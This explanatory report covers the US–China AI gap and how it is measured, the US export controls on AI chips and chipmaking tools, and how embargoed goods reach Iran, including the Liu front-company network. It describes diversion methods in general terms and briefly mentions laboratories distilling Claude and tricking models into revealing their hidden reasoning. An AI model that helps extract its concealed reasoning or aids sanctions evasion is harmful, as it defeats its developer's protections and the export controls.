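# Technology theft as a means of closing the AI gap with the United States and its allies

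## The AI gap and what a state can steal to close it

The AI gap is the difference in capability between two countries' best artificial intelligence (AI). The United States leads in frontier models, the most capable of their time. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, American developers built all of them between 2023 and the end of 2025. China is some months behind, and Iran is much further back. The US government and several allies forbid the sale of advanced AI chips, and of many machines that make them, to these rivals. A state in that position can develop its own technology, copy what others publish, buy what the rules forbid, or steal. How far illegal buying and theft can close the gap depends on what goes into a frontier model and which of those ingredients a state can smuggle or steal.

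### What goes into a frontier model

Production starts with the AI chip, a processor (usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU) that does enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China design the circuits, and a separate factory, called a foundry, prints them onto silicon wafers using lithography. Heffernan (2026) notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that the Dutch firm ASML does not ship its most advanced lithography machines to China. China's main foundry, SMIC, uses older ones, and Heffernan cites a think-tank estimate that only 26% of the chips from its 7-nanometre process work, against 90% at TSMC in Taiwan. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of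 chips Huawei makes by the performance of each and get roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total.

Thousands of these chips go into a data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. Electricity is the one input China has in abundance. The chips also need software that turns a model's mathematics into instructions for the hardware. Nvidia's version, CUDA, is mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese equivalents as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips whenever they can get them.

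To build the model itself, developers need data, training code, and people who know which of many plausible methods will work. The data now includes simulated tasks on which a model practises and is graded automatically. Finding out which methods work is expensive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their compute (computing power) on experiments, more than on the final training runs. A stolen secret that spares a developer a few hundred failed experiments is therefore valuable.

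Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who has the file can run the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so lawfully with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose maker publishes the weights for anyone to download. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the file from a public website and ran the model on rented servers with Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips, so even free weights require expensive hardware.

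### Three ways to measure the gap

Most press reports give the gap in months. An analyst finds the American model that a rival's newest model matches and counts the months since the American one came out. By Epoch AI's figures, Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the tests. CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about as capable as American models two months old. On CAISI's own tests, which it had fixed in advance and which include unpublished questions, the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5, then eight months old. Unpublished questions matter because a developer can train on public ones, deliberately or not.

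Release dates also distort estimates of the gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the American lead. That figure is a personal estimate, but the lead does seem longer than release dates suggest.

The second measure is points on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. CAISI uses a method from school testing that treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI then stretches the scale so that every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek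 V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if the Chinese model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

Other scales give quite different impressions of the gap. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that top Chinese models trailed by just 3%, based on LiveBench scores of 81.1 and 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the leading American model 65 points and the leading Chinese one 47 on another index. New American releases and a change in how that index works explain some of the difference. Probably more of it arises because strong models all score near the maximum on easy tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5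 by three percentage points on one set of competition mathematics and by 34 on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the two countries' top models had "closed almost completely", and in the same overview noted growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks.

The size of the gap also depends on what is tested. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it placed above the best public American models in a ranking of front-end coding (the visible part of websites), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in 41 attempts to build a working attack on a web browser's engine, Kimi K3 never gained full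 control of the target, while the strongest American models did so in an average of 20.

A gap measured in points does not convert neatly into one measured in months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, and that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by eight points, or four months. At 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months. The figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps, so a follower can match the best model of last spring and still score well below one released last week.

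The third measure, compute, is the amount of hardware, usually counted in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip launched in 2022. Analysts divide a chip's peak operations per second, at 8-bit precision, by those of an H100 (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). Huawei's Ascend 910C comes to about 0.76 and Nvidia's B300 to about 2.5. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the compute at Horinger. It infers the power supply from the number of cooling units, and the number of chips from the power supply. The resulting estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. The 81,000 figure is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

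Measuring the gap in months or points compares finished models, while compute indicates what a country can build next. Epoch AI considers compute the most important factor in determining who can compete at the frontier. It is still a crude measure, because peak arithmetic speed leaves out memory, networking and the skill of the people in charge. Epoch AI estimates, in figures it admits are speculative, that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI had used for o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match.

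### Theft, illicit transfer and copying

Politicians and newspapers often use "theft" for acts that the law treats quite differently. In the strict sense, theft means taking what the owner keeps secret, as when an engineer copies chip designs to a private account or a hacker copies a file of model weights. The usual legal term for what is taken is "trade secret", which means valuable business information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

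In an illicit transfer, the buyer pays for the goods, and the offence lies in where they end up. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Illicit technology transfers to countries of concern* lists the usual methods, including front companies, some of which exist for a single day, and forged end-user certificates, which name the final recipient. It also points out that much of this trade breaks no local law. Fewer than 40 states enforce Western sanctions. In nearly 150 others, only UN Security Council restrictions officially apply, so a shipment that violates US law can be legal in the port it passes through.

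Breach of contract is milder. If a customer pays for an online service and then uses it in a way the terms forbid, the company can close the account or sue.

Lawful copying includes reading published papers, hiring a rival's staff, downloading open weights, and taking a purchased product apart to see how it works (reverse engineering). Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. American companies also build on Chinese work. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reverse engineering can also become illicit transfer. The Elcano Royal Institute describes genuine end users who dismantle a machine, design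 a replica and sell it to a client unknown to the exporter.

ChinaTalk groups most of these methods under the term "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind the leader. The term covers stolen weights, blog posts and even gossip at San Francisco parties. This grouping is sensible for estimating how much a follower gains from the leader's work, but less helpful to a government deciding whom to prosecute.

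Suppose a Chinese laboratory buys access to Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic, through a reseller who conceals the real customer. The laboratory asks Claude millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. (Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.) This is hard to call theft, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers and somebody paid for every answer. No chip crossed a border either. If the terms of service forbid training rival models, there is a breach of contract, but the account belongs to the reseller and the laboratory may never have agreed to the terms. Distillation itself is a common method, and it is lawful when the developer owns the stronger model or the model's licence allows it.

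According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning their models produce before answering. A laboratory that tricks a model into revealing this reasoning obtains something the owner has taken steps to conceal, which comes close to the definition of a trade secret. The same series of requests may therefore involve a breach of contract for collecting the ordinary answers and, arguably, theft for extracting the reasoning.

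### What each thing is worth to the taker

The table sets out what a state might take, by whichever of these routes.

| What the state takes | What it gets | How fast it ages | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Computing power from the first day | Over years, as parts fail and newer chips do more | Electricity, cooling, networking, software, spares |
| High-bandwidth memory | A scarce component for home-made AI chips | With each chip generation | A chip design and a foundry |
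| Chipmaking machines | The means to print chips year after year | Slowest of all | Trained operators, spare parts, many other machines |
| Chip designs | A blueprint, or hints for its own designers | With each chip generation | A foundry that can print equally fine circuits |
| Training code and research secrets | Fewer failed experiments | Within months, as rivals work out the same methods | Compute, data, people who understand the code |
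| Training data and practice tasks | Ready-made teaching material | Within months, as sellers cut the price | Compute and training code |
| Model weights | A working copy of the model | Within months, as free models catch up | High-end chips to run it |
| A rival model's answers | Cheap teaching material for its own model | Until a stronger model appears | A model to train, compute, further training by trial and error |
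| An expert's know-how | Judgement about what works | Gradually, once the expert leaves the leading laboratory | An employer with enough compute |

Chips are the simplest target. They work as soon as someone plugs them in, and they hold their value fairly well. A B300 does only two and a half times the work of an H100, which is four years old. But hardware wears out, and buyers of smuggled servers cannot return broken ones to Nvidia under warranty.

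A chip design is nearly useless without a factory that can make it. Engineers design a chip for a particular manufacturing process, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei has only 5-to-7-nanometre-class processes, so stolen designs for a finer process would need a thorough redesign. Smuggling components has a similar limit. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

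Model weights are an attractive target because a single file holds years of work. Their advantage is short-lived, however, because the thief competes with everyone who downloads an open-weight model for free. On Epoch AI's average for 2026, weights stolen from the best public model would stay ahead of the free ones for about four months. If the lag grows to nine months, which Tom's Hardware now considers possible, the advantage would last correspondingly longer. Weights stolen before the model's release would stay ahead for longer still. The thief can run the model, adjust it and remove its safeguards. But the file contains no training data, training code or record of failed experiments, so the thief would not learn from it how to build the next model.

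Someone could learn that from the research secrets, but only if they had the chips to use them. Epoch AI observes that a laboratory that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leader would keep advancing.

China can use nearly everything in the table because it has its own chip designers and foundries, plentiful electricity, and laboratories within months of the frontier. Its main shortage is of good chips. Iran can use mainly things that work without an industry to support them. Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025) describes the country's isolation, state-run research and weak private sector. Iran allotted some $100 million to AI development in the year from March 2024, about a sixtieth of the cost of Horinger alone.

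## Which exports are forbidden, and how the rules work

US law bars American companies from selling anything to Iranian customers unless a regulation or licence permits it. It allows trade with China by default, but forbids selling goods above a technical threshold, delivering to named organisations, and delivering for certain purposes. An American firm can ship an ordinary office server to Shanghai with little more than customs paperwork, but it would need a licence to ship the same server to Tehran and would almost certainly not get one.

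### The embargo on Iran

The legal basis for the ban on exports to Iran is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows the president to restrict dealings with a foreign country after declaring a national emergency. President Clinton declared one over Iran in 1995, and every president since has renewed it. The Treasury Department's Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations forbid anyone in the United States, and American citizens and companies anywhere, to supply goods, technology or services to Iran, directly or indirectly. This includes a sale to a trader in Dubai if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the goods will go on to Iran. The ban also applies to foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

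The American embargo on Iran covers services, including renting out processors in a data centre and answering questions with a model, so an American company may not sell either to an Iranian bank. There are exceptions for food, medicine and published information. A standing permission, widened in 2022, also allows consumer devices and software that ordinary Iranians use to communicate, but none of these exceptions covers a rack of GPUs.

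A second layer of rules comes from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which first put AI chips on its control list in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send them to China and, on anti-terrorism grounds, to Iran, Syria and North Korea. It also listed a class of weaker chips under the anti-terrorism controls alone, so a chip too slow to need a licence for China may still need one for Iran. Foreign products containing American parts usually fall under the US rules when controlled American content exceeds 25% of their value, but for Iran the limit is 10%.

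### The AI chip formula

Whether a chip needs a licence for China depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the computation a neural network requires. The formula multiplies by 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Manufacturers count the same way on their data sheets, so the usual shortcut is to multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

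Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it performs 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Multiplying by bit length keeps the score steady when a chip trades precision for speed. If two formats give different scores, the higher one counts. Data sheets for newer chips often list a doubled speed that the chip reaches only by skipping zeros, and BIS ignores the doubling.

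In October 2022 BIS required a licence for chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it could be sold to Chinese customers without a licence. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. The slower link doesn't affect the speed of a single chip, but it makes thousands of chips wait longer for each other's results when they train one model together. Skilled engineers can offset some of this delay.

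A year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency replaced these criteria with simpler ones. It dropped the link speed, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. For weaker chips it introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Without a density test, a company could have split one large processor into several small ones, each scoring under 4,800, and wired them together. A data-centre chip below 4,800 now needs a licence if it meets any of these conditions:

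- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

The first condition puts a chip in the same class as those above 4,800. The other two define a lower class, for which BIS has at times allowed easier terms outside China.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China, October 2022 | Licence for China, October 2023 |
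|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. It has the same silicon area as the H100, 814 square millimetres, but less than a sixth of its arithmetic speed. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 are just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

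The formula left out memory. The H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than an H100, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it, by letter, to get a licence for the H20 and any chip with comparable memory or link speed. BIS can use such a letter to impose a requirement on one company without changing the published thresholds. It began granting H20 licences that summer.

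The 2023 rule also changed which buyers needed a licence, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists the changes. BIS extended its presumption of denial to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), which include China and Iran. Under this presumption, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant has an unusually strong case. A firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places needs a licence even when it takes delivery elsewhere. For a few high-end gaming chips, BIS requires only advance notice.

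Companies complained that they had no time to adapt. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and parts. Some companies also complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rules. BIS denied this but rewrote the chip entry to make the calculation easier.

### Forbidden buyers and forbidden purposes

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In most cases the requirement covers everything under US jurisdiction, including products too simple to be on the control list. BIS can add a company for acting against US security or foreign policy interests, without a court conviction. Four of the Chinese organisations on the list in 2022 were added because the government believed their supercomputers were used for nuclear weapons work. *Commerce Department Strengthens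 Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) records that BIS added 140 more names in one day that December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that BIS recently blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and several affiliates of Megaspeed, a cloud company that US authorities have investigated for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China.

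A listed company can get around the restrictions by setting up a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025 BIS tried to fix this by extending the restrictions to any firm at least 50% owned by listed organisations, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) explains. About six weeks later, the US suspended the change until 9 November 2026 in exchange for China suspending its own export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

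An export can also require a licence because of its intended use. In 2022 BIS restricted goods for any Chinese "supercomputer", which it defined as a system that performs at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, or about 1,180 cubic metres (quoted in KPMG, 2022). Other provisions cover military users and factories that make advanced chips. An American citizen who helps a Chinese factory make the most advanced chips also needs a licence, even if no American product is involved. BIS justified this by pointing to China's policy of merging civilian and military industry, which makes it difficult to tell where a particular chip will end up.

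### Goods made outside the United States

Factories in Taiwan make most AI chips, so a law that covered only shipments from American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some foreign-made items. An exporter first checks whether American technology or software directly produced the item, or whether the item came from a plant with essential equipment that is itself a product of American technology. If so, the exporter checks the destination and buyer. If the results of both checks match one of the rule's versions, the item needs a US licence, as if it had been made in the United States.

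Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, and nearly every chip designer uses American design software, so the answer to the first question is almost always yes. In 2020 the US used the rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC, which made its chips at the time. In 2022 BIS created two more versions, for advanced chips and for supercomputers, and applied a stricter version to 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. A 2023 version covers foreign-made electronics of the kind found in Iranian drones.

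The 2022 rule also restricts what leaves China. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip with American software and wants a foreign foundry to make it, the company needs a US licence to send the design files abroad. If it sends them without one, the foundry breaks the law by using them.

A foundry cannot always tell what a customer's chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to carry out additional checks. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer is on an approved or authorised list, or other evidence, such as a transistor count too low for a powerful AI chip, rebuts the presumption. In November 2026 BIS cut the number of ways to rebut it. Holland & Knight's *Controls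 In The Cloud* (2026) notes the odd result that chip designers headquartered in Israel can no longer qualify as "authorised", while those headquartered in Taiwan can.

### Chipmaking machines, memory and the allies

The US also restricts exports of chipmaking equipment, because a country that can make its own AI chips has less need to smuggle them. The controls cover equipment for making advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and the two main kinds of advanced memory chip. But ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan are among the most important suppliers, so the US needed their governments to act too, whether willingly or under pressure. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the international body that usually coordinates such controls, works by consensus and includes Russia, so the allies have acted through their own national laws.

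The Dutch government has never granted ASML a licence to export its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. From September 2023 it also required licences for the better machines of the previous generation, and a year later it added two older models. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Its rule does not mention China, but sellers need individual permission for exports there and face simpler procedures for friendly countries.

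South Korea matters mainly because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Seoul imposed no comparable ban of its own. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to the Korean companies by putting this memory on its control list and adding two versions of the foreign direct product rule. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry. The limit of two gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory's package is low enough to cover all the high-bandwidth memory then in production. The same rules, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), also covered foreign-made chipmaking machines. BIS exempted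 Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

Taiwan has a licensing system for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. It probably contributes more to the controls through TSMC's compliance with American rules. If TSMC were free to make Huawei's best designs, the low output of China's own factories would matter much less.

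### Knowledge shared inside the United States

An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, explaining a controlled chip design to an Iranian colleague in California counts as an export to Iran.

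This rule has a large gap for China. When BIS imposed its new licence requirement on AI chip technology in 2022, it exempted deemed exports. A Chinese citizen can therefore help design an advanced AI chip at an American company without a licence under that requirement, although other controls may cover some of the technology. BIS also let foreign staff keep working with technology for weaker chips that they already used lawfully, and required a licence only for anything beyond it. In 2023 it invited comments on how controls should apply to deemed exports. BIS was probably cautious because American chip companies employ many Chinese engineers. These companies have to protect this technology mainly with contracts, access restrictions and trade secret law.

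### A worldwide rule that never took effect

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the entire world, with exceptions for trusted countries and small orders. BIS also proposed to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, which would have been the first American export control on the models themselves.

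The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) gives the date as 13 May. The administration promised a replacement, which took eighteen months. Meanwhile, many companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. In May 2026 BIS had to remind them that Chinese-owned firms needed licences even outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* recounts. When BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it also removed the entry for model weights from the control list, though stealing weights remains a crime under other laws.

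### The terms for selling H200s to China

In late 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers. The chip does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has more and faster memory, and its TPP of 15,824 is more than three times the licensing threshold. Exporting it still requires a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

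AMD's MI325X falls just within the limits, with a total processing performance of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 far exceeds them, at about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s. The policy applies only to chips already on sale in the United States on 15 January 2026, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fall just below the new limits, as it did with the H20 under earlier rules.

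An exporter has to meet a long list of conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- The computing power sold to China and Macau in any one model may not exceed half of what American customers have received in that model.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment on US soil.
- The buyer must not be a military user and must screen anyone who rents the chips.
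- The exporter must name remote users from China, Iran, Russia and five other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

Because of the laboratory test, chips made in Taiwan must travel through the United States on their way to China. The policy also favours Chinese companies' data centres in China over their data centres abroad. If Alibaba applies to buy H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou, its application is considered on its merits, while an application for one in Singapore faces a presumption of denial. American officials may prefer to know where the chips are, but the arrangement puts the most advanced chips Alibaba can lawfully buy inside China. The text of the January rule does not require that the US government receive 25% of the revenue, although Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000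 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* attributes that requirement to it.

From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved sales of 879,000 chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to ship, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. If all were H200s, they would provide more than ten times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's site at Horinger. However, it is unclear how many of the approved chips arrived. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips although the Pentagon had already listed it as a company linked to China's military. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, including those with licences.

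### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them. BIS had advised that supplying computing power was not an export, because the provider sent no goods, software or technology to the customer. Data centres multiplied in countries near China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

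The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted this business since 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s, which matches dividing 12 million by each chip's TPP of 15,824. Horinger has more than a hundred times that amount of TPP.

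A Malaysian operator that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese laboratory would need a licence because the chips' combined TPP is 15.8 million. This applies even if the chips arrived years ago and somebody else imported them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a change to a restricted use counts as a new transfer. The operator would still need a licence if it divided the chips between two buildings that are "linked", meaning that they share work as one system. Operators that already supply such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

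The exporter has to investigate its customer's customers. If a data centre's operator cannot or will not say who uses its chips, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Indirect access counts too, so the operator must consider whether a permitted customer is training a model on behalf of a Chinese company. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as a social media feed, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify for the exemption.

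BIS has gone further by retroactively reinterpreting an existing rule. Since 2023 the rule has required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now holds that this wording always covered cases where a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power, and that companies that read it differently should report themselves. Many had good reason to read it differently, given the agency's own advice on cloud services.

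The legal authority for the new control is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

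### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight says the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for deals among preapproved companies.

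In early December there was no sign of quick approvals. The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* reports that cloud companies in Asia are rushing to secure licences while their lenders wait. Zankore, an Indonesian company that Nvidia is helping to develop, has not yet drawn on a loan facility of up to $3.1 billion because its banks want to know whether it may lawfully receive and use the chips. The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia* reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Washington for a list of importers because his government does not know who they are.

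### Chip provisions in the defence bill

BIS can reverse its own rules, as it has done in the last two years. Congress is now close to putting some restrictions into law through the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to include three measures, although neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

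For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the version first introduced in the House would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and a chance to block them by joint resolution.

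Under the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, American officials would first negotiate with key allies and then apply US controls to foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier draft would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current draft would instead require them to get American permission. This is weaker but potentially important, because lithography machines need regular maintenance.

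The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country. The version that a House committee approved in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement and let it choose among methods such as electronic location checks and inspections (Rehman, 2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman objects that the inspections were to be "periodic" rather than random, which could give smugglers time to prepare.

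## How restricted goods reach Iran

The embargo leaves Iran's armed forces with no lawful way to buy American technology, so their purchasing agents arrange for someone else to appear as the buyer. OFAC, the Treasury Department's sanctions office, warned in an advisory on Iran's missile programme that these agents seek American integrated circuits and precision optical parts, directly from US companies and through third countries. The cases that US authorities have described in most detail concern missile and drone parts, radio equipment and computer networks. The authorities don't mention data-centre GPUs in any of the cases below, but these cases are still the best available guide to how an AI chip would reach Iran, because a smuggler who can get a controlled encryption device to Tehran through Dubai can probably send a GPU along the same route.

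### The Liu network, from order to delivery

In January 2024 American prosecutors announced charges against four Chinese nationals in *United States v. Liu*. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Nationals Charged with Illegally Exporting U.S.-Origin Electronic Components to Iran*, the group, led by Baoxia Liu, deceived American companies into supplying Iran's military from May 2007 until at least July 2020. All four were fugitives when the charges became public. Iran Watch's *Rewards for Justice* (2025) reproduces a March 2025 State Department offer that names them and promises up to $15 million for information on the finances of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The account that follows is the prosecutors' and has not been tested at trial.

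The orders came from two Iranian companies. Shiraz Electronics Industries makes radar and other military electronics and belongs to Iran's defence ministry. Rayan Roshd Afzar makes drone components and aerospace software, and has ties to both the ministry and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which is separate from the regular army and runs much of Iran's missile and drone programme. Both companies are under US sanctions, so an American distributor that checked the sanctions list would have turned them away.

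Liu and her associates ordered the goods in the name of Chinese companies instead. *Case Study on smuggling sensitive U.S.-origin items through Chinese front companies* (Cheng, 2024) lists four of these fronts, which the group used interchangeably. One advertised itself as a supplier of electronic components and another as a specialist in thermal imaging. Two of the four had the same Iranian director, who was also chairman of Rayan Roshd Afzar. At least some of the Chinese side therefore seems to have been part of the customer's own operation, with Liu's group doing the purchasing.

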